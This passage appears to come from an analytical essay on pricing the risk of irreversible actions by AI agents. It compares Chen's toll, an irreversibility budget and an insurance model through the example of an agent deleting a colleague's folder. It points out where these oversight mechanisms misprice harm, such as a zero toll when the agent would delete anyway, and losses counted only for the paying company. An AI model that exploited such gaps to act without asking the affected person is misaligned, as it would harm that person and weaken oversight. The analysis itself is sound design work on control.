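| The colleague can never say whether she needs it | $400 | $165 | $200 | −$5 |
| A day's delay costs $90 | $400 | $165 | $200 | −$12 |
| 4% chance that she needs it | $0 | $46 | $112 | $7.20 |

The damage is the same in the first three rows, so each price stays the same, but the right decision changes. In the second row, the agent learns nothing by waiting. In the third, her answer is still useful, but waiting for it costs too much. Deletion is worth $100 in these two rows, and each price is higher than that, so an agent that had to pay the price out of the $100 would keep the folder when it should delete it.

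As with a side-effect penalty, a charge for damage gives an agent a reason to ask only if the answer can change the charge. Chen's toll can change because it depends on everything the agent has learned so far. If ρ is the average, the toll falls from $80 to zero once the colleague says the folder is junk, so an agent that plans ahead needs no separate option value. The irreversibility budget sets its charges mainly by type of action, so the colleague's answer would matter only if the operator had created a separate type for deletions that the owner has approved. In the insurance model, the uncertainty score depends only on the type of action, so a deletion that the colleague has approved gets the same score as one that nobody has checked.

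The insurance model does account for learning in its rule for reviewing actions, which is to intervene if the expected claim avoided is larger than the cost of intervening. For the folder, asking the colleague avoids an expected loss of $80 and costs the user $24, a difference of $56, as before. The rule works only if the cost of intervening includes everything the user gives up, not just the reviewer's time.

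Chen's toll also depends on what the agent will do after taking the safe default. If it will delete the folder tomorrow without asking, the colleague's expected loss is $80 whether the agent deletes today or waits, so the toll for deleting today is zero. If it will ask first, the toll is $80. An insurer that assumed the agent wouldn't ask would therefore charge it nothing to delete the folder today.

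These systems also keep accounts for whoever runs or buys the agent, not for everyone it might harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's principals are agents, workflows and tenants, Chen groups actions by legal entity among other things, and Xu and colleagues price each customer's risk. If the user and the colleague work for the same company, a $400 loss to either produces the same charge. Ten $40 losses count the same whether they fall on ten people or one. If the colleague works for another company that shares the server, her loss may count only if the user's company would have to pay for it.

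An operator could extend the irreversibility budget by giving each affected person an account with its own limit. If the colleague's limit were $100 a day, the $400 charge would exceed it, and the program would block the deletion until she approved it, even if the company's account could easily cover the charge. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler already allow a charge to list separate amounts for money, data and other kinds of loss, so the same method could keep a separate amount for each person. The program would still need to identify the folder's owner.
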